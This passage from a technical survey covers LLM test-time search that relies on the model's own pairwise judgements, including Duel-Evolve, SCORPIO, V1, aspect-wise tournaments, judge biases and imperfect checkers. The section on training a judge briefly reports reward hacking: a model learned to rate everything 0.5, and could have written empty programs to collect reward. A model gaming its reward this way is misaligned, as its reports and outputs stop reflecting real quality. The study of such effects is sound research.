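and its rating then changes by k × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. A gap of ln 3 corresponds to about 191 Elo points. With k = 32, a candidate that beats an opponent rated 191 points higher gains 24 points, and one that loses to it drops 8. Elo is cheap to update, but the final ratings depend on the order of the matches.

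### How certain each strength is

If A beats B in their only comparison, the basic Bradley-Terry fit gives an infinite gap between their strengths. Duel-Evolve uses a Bayesian version, which starts from a prior belief about the strengths and gives each one a probability distribution. It computes these distributions with the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable strengths and approximates the uncertainty around them with a bell curve.

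Suppose the prior for each strength has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If A wins its only comparison with B, the most probable gap between their strengths is about 0.7, with a standard deviation of 1.18. If A wins three of four comparisons, the most probable gap is still about 0.7, but the standard deviation falls to 0.85. A search that kept only the estimated gap would lose this difference in uncertainty, which it needs to decide where another comparison would help.

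### Spending comparisons on likely winners

Duel-Evolve keeps up to 200 candidates, which form 19,900 possible pairs. Judging each pair in both orders would take 39,800 calls, many of them comparing candidates with no realistic chance of being the best.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, handles this kind of problem by drawing at random from the current beliefs. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016) adapted it to choosing pairs. With Bradley-Terry strengths, a simple version draws a value for each candidate from its distribution and picks the candidate with the highest value. It then picks an opponent using new draws for the other candidates. In the example with three wins in four, B's draw would be higher than A's about 21% of the time. A candidate with a low estimate but few comparisons will also sometimes get a high draw and be compared again, while one that has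 lost many comparisons almost never will.

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, gives the theoretical guarantee. With K candidates and T comparisons, the expected total loss from comparing candidates other than the best grows no faster than K² log T, so the average loss per comparison shrinks toward zero. The guarantee assumes a fixed set of candidates and an independent random result for each comparison. But Duel-Evolve keeps adding candidates, and a model that misjudges a pair of texts once will often repeat the same error.

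Experiments on a related task give the rule some support. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, used it to find good prompts without labelled examples, and their ablations, which removed parts of the method, favoured keeping the rule. Karlekar and colleagues don't compare the rule with choosing pairs at random, so its contribution to Duel-Evolve's results is unknown.

### One round of the search

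The model first writes a batch of candidates from the problem alone. Each round, which the paper calls a generation, then goes as follows:

1. **Compare.** Double Thompson Sampling picks pairs. The model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and can choose either candidate or a tie. The method keeps the result only if the same candidate wins both times.
2. **Update.** The method refits the strengths and their uncertainties, and prunes the population if it has more than 200 candidates.
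3. **Choose parents.** It picks five or six parents for each new candidate, using a mixture of Thompson sampling and a preference for recent candidates.
4. **Write children.** The model reads the problem and the parents, with a warning that the parents may contain mistakes, and writes a new solution.

Children join the population instead of replacing it, as in Squeeze Evolve's circle-packing run. After the last round, the method returns the candidate it estimates to be best.

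Judging each pair in both orders removes the effect of a preference for whichever solution comes first, because a judge that chooses by position contradicts itself when the order changes. It also filters out some random mistakes. If each verdict were independently right 70% of the time, the two would agree in 58% of cases, and 84% of the agreed verdicts would be right. But two verdicts from the same model on the same texts are far from independent, since a judge that marks down a correct solution for its style will do so in both orders.

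### Experiments on mathematics

Karlekar and colleagues tested Duel-Evolve with two small open models from Google.

| | MathBench | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-3-4b-it | Gemma-3-27b-it, compressed to 4 bits |
| Problems | 150 | 99 |
| Generations | 150 | 200 |
| New candidates per generation | 12 | 40 |
| Parents per candidate | 6 | 5 |
| Candidates written per problem | About 1,800 | About 8,000, including duplicates |
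| Outside feedback | None | Results on 1–4 public tests |
| Final accuracy | 94.0% | 37.4% |

The MathBench problems are multiple-choice word problems with four options, 50 each from middle school, high school and college. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in the first ten generations and reached 94% by generation 64. Final accuracy was 98% on the middle school problems and 92% on both the high school and college problems.

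Three of the six baselines were a single attempt, a single attempt with worked examples in the prompt, and majority voting. The fourth, best-of-N, ranked independent samples with the same comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry model as Duel-Evolve. The fifth, *Feedback Descent*, keeps one current best solution, writes one new candidate at a time and has a judge choose between the two. The sixth, GEPA, uses labelled examples to evolve the instructions given to the model instead of the solutions.

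The preprint's abstract reports a 20-point lead for Duel-Evolve on MathBench, but the body reports a 22-point lead over the strongest baseline, Feedback Descent, which scored about 72%. Voting, best-of-N and worked examples scored lower than Feedback Descent and close to one another.

The paper's main ablation is Best-of-N, which keeps the judge but removes the evolution. Its low score means that the gain came from running the loop, not just from comparing independent samples. It is less clear which part of the loop produced the gain. The strengths determine which candidates become parents, but Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA) also improves its candidates, and it picks groups at random. Karlekar and colleagues didn't test RSA or a version of their own method with random parents, either of which would show how much the preferences add to plain rewriting.

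The comparison with Feedback Descent is also uneven. The paper plots accuracy against generations, but in each generation Duel-Evolve writes 12 candidates and Feedback Descent writes one. That count excludes the calls Duel-Evolve makes to compare candidates. Duel-Evolve's lead would probably shrink under a fairer budget, though it is large enough that it might not disappear.

As on GPQA-Diamond, each question has four options, so even a first batch of random guesses would almost always include the right letter. The harder part was recognising the right answer and spreading it.

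### What the LiveCodeBench runs could see

Each LiveCodeBench problem has a few public tests, usually three, and a larger set of hidden tests, with a median of 25 per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test. The search never used the hidden tests, but it ran every candidate on the public ones and added the results to the prompts for writing new programs and for comparing two programs. Both prompts also included a warning that a program can pass the public tests and still be wrong.

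The public tests make this a borderline case of verifier-free search, so the abstract's statement that the method requires no ground-truth labels during the search needs qualification. MathBench is the cleaner test because the model received only the question and its options.

The judge's prompt also gives detailed guidance on what to prioritize. A complete program that runs comes first, followed by correct reading of the input, then an algorithm fast enough for the largest allowed input, and only then correctness, efficiency and unusual cases. The prompt also lists which running times are acceptable for each input size. Somebody with experience of programming contests had to write this guidance, even though it isn't a scoring function, and a different task would need different guidance.

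Two other additions helped the search avoid repeating itself. Each program carried up to 500 characters of notes on lessons from earlier attempts, and the model could revise these notes. The method also discarded any program with the same code structure as an earlier one. For some problems this removed half of each batch, so Karlekar and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.2, from the 0.7 they used on MathBench.

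Duel-Evolve solved 37 of the 99 problems. Karlekar and colleagues report that it led comparable iterative methods by more than 12 percentage points in the preprint and more than 11 in the abstract for an ICLR 2026 workshop, a difference of only about one problem.

More importantly, the headline figure is Duel-Evolve's lead over Feedback Descent and GEPA, and best-of-N did better than both. The gain from evolution over simply ranking independent programs is therefore smaller than that figure. Karlekar and colleagues suggest the higher temperature helped best-of-N by making its samples more varied. They also stopped GEPA after 125 iterations because it was so slow, and assumed its accuracy would stay the same until the end.

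### The same idea without running any code

OpenDeepThink, which Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026, also uses the Bradley-Terry model to combine a model's comparisons of its own candidates. It doesn't run any code, so its programming results don't depend on public tests, and it uses far fewer model calls than Duel-Evolve.

Duel-Evolve starts with 20 programs and compares each with four random others. It discards the bottom quarter and has the model rewrite the rest using the criticisms from their comparisons. The original versions of the top quarter also stay in the pool. After three such rounds, each program takes part in ten comparisons, and the highest-ranked program is the answer. This takes about 285 model calls: 20 for the first programs, 55 for each round and 100 for the final comparisons.

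Zhou and colleagues tested Duel-Evolve with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 192 contest problems. Accuracy rose from 61% for a single attempt to 83%, which equals the first population's pass@20. The table covers the 64 hardest problems, where a single attempt was right at most 35% of the time.

| Method | Calls per problem | Accuracy of the chosen program |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 11% |
| 20 programs, 4 comparisons each | 60 | 23% |
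| 20 programs, 14 separate ratings each | 300 | 26% |
| Six rounds of self-refinement, then 8 ratings each | 300 | 41% |
| OpenDeepThink | 285 | 50% |

On the first 20 programs, 40 comparisons did nearly as well as 280 ratings. Most of the final improvement came from better programs, since the average program in the population went from 11% to 36% correct. Self-refinement raised the average almost as much, to 33%, but rating programs separately was a worse way to find the good ones afterwards.

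The criticisms from the comparisons also help modestly with rewriting. Zhou and colleagues rewrote 306 wrong programs once each. Without feedback, 48 became correct, compared with 52 with praise alone and 74 with criticisms from four comparisons. Duel-Evolve's programming prompt includes explanations of a recent win and a recent loss for each parent, and this result suggests that the explanations of losses are the useful part.

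The search rarely helped with problems that were too hard for the model. In runs with two weaker Gemini models, the first populations contained no correct program for 17 problems, and the share of correct programs for each of these problems never exceeded 5% in later generations.

### When the preferences are wrong

A model may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of strengths can represent. If each of the three wins one comparison and loses one, Bradley-Terry gives them equal strengths and treats the cycle as noise. Double Thompson Sampling was designed to cope with cycles, because it looks for the candidate that beats the most others, which exists even when preferences are cyclic. Combining it with Bradley-Terry strengths removes that protection. Karlekar and colleagues don't report how often cycles occurred. A few cycles among weak candidates would do little harm, but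 one among the leading candidates would make the final choice close to arbitrary.

Systematic errors are more serious, because extra comparisons don't cancel them. If a confident wrong solution beats a careful correct one in 60% of comparisons, more comparisons only strengthen the wrong ranking. Majority voting fails in a similar way when the most common answer is wrong. Evolution can make the problem worse, since the preferred solution becomes a parent and its features spread to the children. Karlekar and colleagues acknowledge that their method will amplify such biases, including a preference for confidence over correctness. They may even encourage this preference on MathBench, where they prompt the model to pick the candidate with the "most convincing" reasoning and final answer.

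On MathBench, the search showed no sign of drifting away from correct answers. Accuracy reached 94% by generation 64 and was still 94% after generation 150. But in school mathematics, where a model can recheck each step, a convincing argument is usually also correct.

Zhou and colleagues found signs of drift on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. After two generations of OpenDeepThink, the accuracy of the top-ranked answer fell from 58.5% to 54.3%, while majority voting on the same populations improved by 3.1 points. Accuracy rose in mathematics, biology and physics, but fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences, a difference of only two questions out of eight. Still, such a fall would be expected if the search were optimising for the judge's preferences on questions where the judge can't identify the right answer.

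Liu and colleagues' experiments on improving prompts also gave mixed results. Soft Elo uses the model's comparisons instead of measured scores to accept new prompts and choose parents. Across three Qwen3 configurations and four tasks, it did better than GEPA with measured scores in six cases, equalled it in one and did worse in five. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 60.0% on HoVer, a fact-checking task, and fell from 77.0% to 59.3% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Even in these runs, Liu and colleagues used some labels, in the form of validation scores, to decide which version of each prompt to test.

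## How well models rank their own answers

Duel-Evolve works only if the model can tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones. Buvanesh and colleagues measured how often models fail to do this, to explain why selection falls further behind pass@N as the number of candidates grows. They had GPT-OSS-20B choose among its own LiveCodeBench programs with V1, a pairwise comparison method. The selection gap, which is pass@N minus the accuracy of the chosen program, grew from about 5 points with 8 candidates to 11 points with 128. On HMMT, it grew from 6 points to 11.

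### Ranking error

The ranking error is calculated over all pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate for the same problem. It is the share of these pairs in which the wrong candidate scores at least as high as the correct one. For example, if two correct candidates score 9 and 6, and three wrong ones score 7, 6 and 2, then two of the six pairs are errors, because the 7 beats the 6 and the two 6s tie. The ranking error is 33%, but the final choice is still correct because it depends only on the top-scoring candidate.

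Scores change from run to run because the judge's reply is itself a random sample. For a given pair, let Z be 1 if the wrong candidate scores at least as high and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability that Z is 1. Since Z is always 0 or 1, Z² = Z, so the mean of Z² is also p. For any random quantity, the mean of the square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Therefore

p = p² + p(1 − p).

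Buvanesh and colleagues take the probability p that the judge prefers the wrong candidate in a pair, call p² the squared bias and p(1 − p) the variance, and average both over all pairs. The variance is highest at p = 0.5, when the judge is equally likely to prefer either candidate, and zero when the judge always orders the pair the same way, rightly or wrongly. The squared bias is zero only if the judge never prefers the wrong candidate.

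If the model picks the wrong candidate from a pair with probability p = 0.8, the squared bias is 0.64 and the variance is 0.16. If it judges the pair nine times independently and the majority decides, the wrong candidate wins 98% of the time, so the squared bias rises to 0.96 and the variance falls to 0.02. For a pair with p = 0.2, the same nine judgements reduce the error from 20% to 2%. In a pool with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the extra judgements would leave the ranking error at 50% and only turn variance into bias.

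Averaging ratings has a similar effect, because with enough ratings the candidate with the higher mean always wins. Bias in this sense depends on the number of ratings as well as the judge. It falls at first, as averaging lets the correct candidate win the pairs in which it has the higher mean, and then levels off at a floor set by the remaining pairs.

### Three ways to score a pool

In the simplest design, the model sees one candidate at a time and rates it from 1 to 10. These ratings tend to bunch at the top. Singh and colleagues, who developed V1, describe a programming problem on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of its 16 programs full marks, although only four were correct. The model then chose one that was too slow for large inputs. Ties between correct and wrong candidates count as ranking errors, so bunching probably accounts for part of the bias that Buvanesh and colleagues measure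 for this design.

V1 shows the model two candidates together and asks for a rating of each. A candidate's score is its weighted win rate,

μ = Σ w v / Σ w, with w = max(|r − r′| / 9, 0.1),

where the sum runs over its comparisons, v is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and r and r′ are the two ratings. A candidate that wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 6 to 7 gets weights of 0.67 and 0.11, so its score is 0.67/0.78, or 0.86. Clear wins therefore count for more than narrow losses.

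V1 also chooses which candidates to compare. It first includes every candidate in at least two comparisons. It then repeatedly sorts the candidates by score and pairs those with similar scores, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison between near equals is the most informative because its result is the hardest to predict.

Buvanesh and colleagues' own method, SCORPIO (Scoring Candidates Over Random Partitions), replaces the tournament with repeated group ratings. It shuffles the pool, splits it into groups of four and has the model rate each group in one call. After repeating this with new groups, it returns the candidate with the highest average rating. One round over 128 candidates takes 32 calls, compared with 128 for rating them separately, though each call is longer. Used with Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA), SCORPIO stopped faulty replies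 from spreading in large populations.

On one HMMT problem, GPT-OSS-20B rated a wrong solution much lower when it saw other candidates alongside it. The task is to find the smallest possible value of xyz, given three equations in positive numbers x, y and z. The answer is 1/576, but a solver who assumes that all three numbers are greater than 1 gets 576. Of the model's 128 candidates, 45 gave the right answer and 67 gave 576, so a vote would pick 576. Buvanesh and colleagues showed the model one of the wrong solutions by itself 20 times, and it gave full marks 19 times. When the model rated the same solution in random groups of four, it gave it a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 ratings. In the group they print, the model noticed that the answers disagreed, checked whether the numbers had to be greater than 1, and found the mistake.

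The benefit depends on what else is in the group. With 45 of the 128 candidates correct, a random group that contains a given wrong one has a 73% chance of also containing a correct one. If only one candidate were correct, the chance would be 2.4%. Random grouping should therefore help least when correct solutions are rarest.

### V1's results

Singh and colleagues compared V1 with separate ratings, using 16 candidates per problem. On CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, V1 raised accuracy from 66.1% to 73.3% with GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On HMMT, the same models gained 10.0 points (three problems) and 6.7 points (two problems). Part of the advantage could come from V1's extra judging calls, but V1 also did better when each method had 64 calls in total for generating and judging. Under that limit, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the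 programming benchmarks with V1 and 33% with separate ratings.

V1 also did better than RSA on LiveCodeBench, where RSA tends to lose correct programs as it merges them. With GPT-OSS-20B, V1 scored 76% using 16 candidates and 48 comparisons, higher than RSA scored in any of its ten rounds. Singh and colleagues also combined the two methods on AIME 2025, running RSA with 16 candidates and keeping only the top half by V1 score after every second round. This reached 93.3% accuracy in less time than plain RSA needed to reach a similar level.

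Comparing answers can cause errors that rating them separately avoids. In a test on 300 real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared eight patches for a fault in the Django web framework. A short patch worked, but the model preferred one that changed two files and broke something else. When it rated the patches separately, it picked the short one. Singh and colleagues suggest that a more complicated patch can look more thorough next to a simple one. Over the whole test, the patches chosen by comparison still fixed more bugs, 33.3% against 28.3% for those chosen by separate ratings.

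### The same methods with 128 candidates

Buvanesh and colleagues tested the three designs on pools of 128 candidates from two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B. They used HMMT, LiveCodeBench and puzzles from Reasoning Gym, and measured compute in dollars, including the cost of generating the candidates.

| | HMMT and Reasoning Gym | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| SCORPIO's best accuracy, compared with the better of V1 and separate ratings | 2 to 7 points higher | About the same |
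| Saving when SCORPIO matches that method's best accuracy | 17–41% | 18% with GPT-OSS-20B |

The two papers differ on whether to pair candidates by score or at random. Singh and colleagues found that pairing candidates with similar scores achieved 76.3% on LiveCodeBench with GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 72.5% for random pairing. Buvanesh and colleagues ran SCORPIO with groups of two, so that only the pairing and the scoring formula differed from V1. With the same model and benchmark, random pairs gave a similar or lower ranking error at larger budgets. Close matches are harder to judge, so verdicts vary more between runs and a stable ranking requires more of them.

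Several differences could explain this. Singh and colleagues had 16 candidates and measured only whether the top one was correct, and their lead amounts to about five problems. The formula may also matter, because V1's win rate depends on how strong a candidate's opponents were. Choosing opponents at random therefore adds noise to the win rate, but affects an average of ratings less. Matching also had one advantage in the later tests, a lower bias on LiveCodeBench.

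Putting two or four candidates in each call instead of one reduced both bias and variance for the same amount of compute, but groups of eight had a higher bias on LiveCodeBench, possibly because the model has too much to compare at once.

### Why more judging stops helping

Even with SCORPIO, the accuracy of the chosen answer levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128 across the three benchmarks and two models. The same happened with a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on command-line tasks.

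Ranking error can be split into variance and squared bias. Extra rounds of scoring mainly reduced the variance, which fell by 19–28% between 10 and 20 rounds, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66–87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues fitted a curve to the variance, which fell roughly as 1/√M with the number of rounds M, and extended it to unlimited rounds. They estimated that bias would then make up 91–99% of the error.

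The last figure does not by itself show poor judgment. With unlimited independent ratings, the variance of any pair goes to zero unless the two candidates have exactly the same mean, so bias would approach 100% of the error even for an excellent judge. The amount of remaining error matters more. When Qwen3.5-4B judged its own work, it still put 17% of pairs on HMMT and 23% on LiveCodeBench in the wrong order after 20 rounds. The squared bias had almost stopped falling by then, so further rounds would remove only a small part of that error.

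Even a moderate ranking error can greatly reduce the chance of selecting a correct answer from a large pool, because a correct candidate has to outscore every wrong one to be chosen.

### Training a model to judge its own candidates

Since repeated judging can't remove the bias, another option is to change the judge. Singh and colleagues trained one model to write programs and to compare them at the same time. For each training problem, the model writes four programs, hidden tests check them, and the model then rates them in pairs. The tests are needed only during training.

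The judging reward compares each rating v, rescaled from 0 to 1, with the true result y, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. A rating earns 1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y and nothing otherwise, and the reward for a pair of programs is the average of what the two ratings earn. If the model rates the correct program 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, the reward is 0.9.

The 0.2 cutoff is needed because without it the model learned to rate everything 0.5, which earns a reward of 0.5 every time without any judgement. The model might also start to write empty programs, which are easy to recognise as wrong, if it could earn judging rewards on pairs of wrong programs. Singh and colleagues therefore used only pairs with at least one correct program.

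With 16 candidates, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 53.9% on an older version of LiveCodeBench after 150 steps of training that included judging answers in pairs. A comparison model scored 47.4% after the same training with separate ratings instead of pairs. The model trained on pairs also became better at writing programs. Its single-sample accuracy was 2.7 to 8.7 points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning, even though only half of its training attempts went to solving problems.

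The model did better on all three programming benchmarks when it learned to judge from its own current programs than when it learned from programs written before training began. Singh and colleagues don't report the ranking error, so it's unclear whether the training lowered the bias or mainly made the ratings more consistent.

### Dropping solutions before they are finished

A model can also score partial solutions, so it doesn't have to finish the bad ones. Buvanesh and colleagues start a pool of solutions and pause them every 2,048 tokens. The model reads four partial solutions at a time and estimates how likely each one is to reach a correct answer within the remaining token budget. It does this three times with different random groups, and the procedure then drops the lowest-scoring quarter. After four stages, at most 41 of 128 solutions are left. The model finishes them, and SCORPIO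 picks the winner.

Buvanesh and colleagues compared this with two other ways to score partial solutions. ThinkPRM is a process reward model, trained to judge the steps of a solution. That training makes it a borderline case of verifier-free search. DeepConf uses token confidence, which requires no extra model calls, so they gave it twice as many starting solutions to keep the compute comparable.

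On AIME 2024, which the models already solve well, SCORPIO and DeepConf reached about the same peak accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, SCORPIO's peak accuracy was 10 points above the better of the other two methods with GPT-OSS-20B and 12 points above it with Qwen3.5-4B. Scoring each partial solution three times instead of once added 2 to 6 points.

The lead on LiveCodeBench comes only partly from better pruning, because each method also had its own way of choosing the final program. DeepConf picked the most confident one, and rules of this kind often did worse than a random pick in the tests of consilience. ThinkPRM was also at a disadvantage because its training data was mathematical. A fairer test of pruning would use the same final judge to choose among the solutions left by each of the three methods.

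### Judging one aspect at a time

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) runs a knockout tournament in which the judge compares each pair of solutions using five prompts. For each prompt, the judge picks the better solution in one respect, such as logical soundness, factual accuracy or the handling of edge cases, or answers "no preference". The solution with more votes advances, and ties are broken at random. Each prompt is run with the solutions in both orders, so a tournament with eight candidates takes 7 matches × 5 prompts × 2 orders = 70 calls.

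The table shows results for eight candidates from GPT-5.2, judged by the smaller GPT-5-mini. In "separate approval", the judge answers yes or no for each candidate on each of the same five aspects. In "general comparison", it answers "which solution is better?" five times per match. The figures are per cent accuracy, except for chess moves, where they are a chess engine's evaluation, in pawns, of the resulting position.

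| Task | Majority voting | Separate approval, by aspect | General comparison | Comparison by aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 2022–2026 | 66.0 | 78.0 | 69.3 | **82.7** |
| HMMT, 2025–2026 | 26.9 | 36.6 | 31.2 | **39.8** |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.0 | 12.7 | 11.0 | **15.0** |
| Chess, completing a legal move | 52.7 | 62.0 | 61.7 | **70.0** |
| Chess, choosing a strong move | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.52 | **1.98** |

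Comparison by aspect did best on every task, though its lead over separate approval on HMMT could be due to chance. General comparison did worse than separate approval on every task. Comparing two solutions is therefore not always better than judging each separately, and here the choice of questions made a larger difference. Guan and Du argue that this is because five answers to the same question tend to share the same mistake, while questions about different aspects lead to different mistakes. Varying the questions can therefore reduce bias, whereas repeating one reduces variance.

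Some of the gain may come from varying the wording of the prompts rather than from dividing the judgement into aspects. Of the five prompts for the mathematics contests, two cover general quality or mistakes, and one covers the handling of units, which rarely matters in these problems. A test with five differently worded general questions would show how much the wording contributes.

The method also worked when a model judged its own solutions. GPT-5-mini reached 35.5% accuracy on HMMT this way, compared with 29.0% using separate approval and 25.8% using voting.

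Guan and Du also checked the preferences for cycles and found none in 89–98% of candidate triples when comparing on a single aspect. When a correct solution was matched against a wrong one, the majority of the five prompts picked the correct one 78–92% of the time. A knockout can still eliminate a good candidate because of one bad verdict. On the legal-move task, comparing all 28 possible pairs instead raised accuracy from 70.0% to 75.7%, not far below the pass@8 of 80%, but took four times as many calls.

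On Humanity's Last Exam, with 16 candidates from GPT-5.2, the tournament chose a correct answer on 15.3% of the questions. On another 12.7%, it chose a wrong answer even though at least one candidate was correct. On the remaining 72%, better selection could not have helped because no candidate was correct.

Because the aspects are written in plain language, a user can also add one unrelated to correctness. When Guan and Du added a prompt that favoured concise solutions and gave it three votes, the chosen AIME solutions became 13–16% shorter. Across their tests of conciseness, accuracy never fell by more than three problems. But someone has to choose the aspects, and poorly chosen ones would affect which solutions are selected just as much.

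### The order of the candidates

Some of the errors come from features of the prompt unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models judge pairs of summaries of 200 news articles, showing each pair in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, the share of pairs in which they contradicted themselves by choosing the same position both times ranged from 24% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). Choosing at random would give 50%. The summaries were close in length and content, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a correct and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem.

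The preferred position depended on the prompt's layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary printed next to the article, whether it came first or second. Allowing a tie and prompting the judge to reflect before its verdict reduced the contradictions by 44–65%.

Judges also differ widely in how much the order of the answers affects them. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on a set of summaries, and in 87% of them it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 such verdicts on the same set, with almost no overall preference for either position. A single judge's position preference can also change with the model that wrote the candidates. In Guan and Du's tests on HMMT, GPT-5-mini chose the first solution 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written the candidates and 68% of the time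 when Qwen3-8B had.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when a model rates candidates one at a time, the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores or the criteria still affects the rating.

Order bias is one of the easier biases to handle, because the search controls the order in which candidates are shown. Duel-Evolve discards verdicts that change when the order changes, and Guan and Du replace them with a random choice. SCORPIO shuffles the candidates between rounds, so a fixed preference for one position should mostly average out. The preference still adds variance, which more rounds can reduce.

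### Preference for one's own work

A model may also favour its own text. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers are often better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge model's scores with separate reference judgements of quality.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers that two other models had scored as equally good. Each of 20 judges compared the answers in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. They measured bias as how often a judge picked its own answer, minus a baseline of how often it picked a given answer when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight of the judges favoured their own answers,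 nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Having the judge compare the answers on five separate dimensions reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, which fits Guan and Du's results.

Some of what looks like self-preference is poor judgement on hard questions. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases in which a judge had preferred its own wrong answer to a better one. When they replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, the judge often preferred this one too. After correcting for this, only 51% of the examples from earlier work remained statistically significant. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared when the judge didn't know who had written what. When work was labelled,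 judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered those of work labelled as someone else's, regardless of who had written it.

Self-preference in this strict sense matters little for most of the methods described so far, because one model writes every candidate and a preference for its own work benefits them all equally. It could distort the result only when the candidates come from different models, as in the populations in Squeeze Evolve.

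In pools from a single model, the reasoning that led to a mistake may also make the mistake look right when the model checks it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. They measured a judge's usefulness as the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 69% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 9 points. If the judge accepted only 20% of the wrong ones, the gain would be 27 points.

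The gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged those of a different model family. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues also offer a more benign reason for the small gains. Qwen3 models already check their work while solving, so another check has fewer errors left to catch. A keyword count found such checks in 96% of Qwen3 outputs, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

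### Judges from other models

In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues kept 128 candidates per problem from Qwen3.5-4B and had other models score them with SCORPIO for 20 rounds.

| Judge | HMMT: ranking error | HMMT: accuracy | LiveCodeBench: ranking error | LiveCodeBench: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (itself) | 17% | 67.6% | 23% | 57.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7% | 75.0% | 13% | 71.6% |

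Replacing the judge improved the results more than additional rounds of self-judging did. But the new judge, GPT-OSS-20B, is also a stronger model than the generator, and Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the generator's own family, improved the results too. The gain may therefore come more from the judge's ability than from its independence. A stronger judge might also do as well by solving the problems itself. In Kong and colleagues' tests of consilience, GPT-OSS-20B solved 76.5% of HMMT 2025 problems with a single sample, about the same as it achieved here by judging 128 candidates from a weaker model. This comparison is rough because the settings may have differed.

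Gemma-4-E4B provides better evidence that using an independent judge has some value. On LiveCodeBench its squared bias was almost the same as Qwen3.5-4B's (0.17 against 0.18), but some of their mistakes differed. In 7.7% of pairs only Gemma ranked the correct program higher, and in 6.2% only Qwen did. A panel of both might cancel some of these errors, which neither model could remove by judging again, but Buvanesh and colleagues didn't test one. Its gain would be limited by the pairs that both judges get wrong, which are probably most of each judge's errors.

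## Competitive programming with checkers of varying strength

More rounds of judging can't remove a judge's bias, so better selection requires evidence from another source. Running a program can provide some of that evidence, but many programming tasks come with few tests or none. Competitive programming lets researchers measure how much a checker helps, because they can hide some or all of a problem's tests from the search and still grade the result with the full set.

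*Test-Time Self-Play* (Akira Yoshiyama and colleagues, November 2026) compared four methods on the same competitive programming problems with seven checkers, ranging from one that accepts every program to the full test suite.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect checker

Suppose 10% of a model's programs for a problem are correct. A checker accepts all of these and some of the wrong ones, and the procedure returns an accepted program at random. If the checker accepts everything, the returned program is correct 10% of the time. If it rejects 75% of wrong programs, then out of 1,000 programs it accepts the 100 correct ones and 225 wrong ones, so the returned program is correct 31% of the time. If it rejects 99% of wrong programs, it accepts only nine wrong ones, and the returned program is correct 92% of the time.

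Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, adds the number of samples to this calculation. Let p be the share of programs that are correct, τ the share of correct programs that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong programs that it accepts. A program is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = a + f(1 − p). With N independent programs, the probability of returning a correct one is

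S = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts at least one program, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor doesn't depend on N, so it is an upper limit on the product. The table shows the result for p = 10% and a checker that never rejects a correct program.

| Wrong programs rejected | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
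| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 75% | 10% | 29% | 31% | 31% |
| 99% | 10% | 55% | 89% | 92% |
| 100% | 10% | 57% | 97% | 100% |

With a weak checker, eight samples do nearly as well as unlimited sampling. The ceiling also depends on how hard the problem is. If only 1% of programs are correct, a checker that rejects 99% of wrong ones accepts about as many wrong programs as correct ones, so its ceiling is about 50%.

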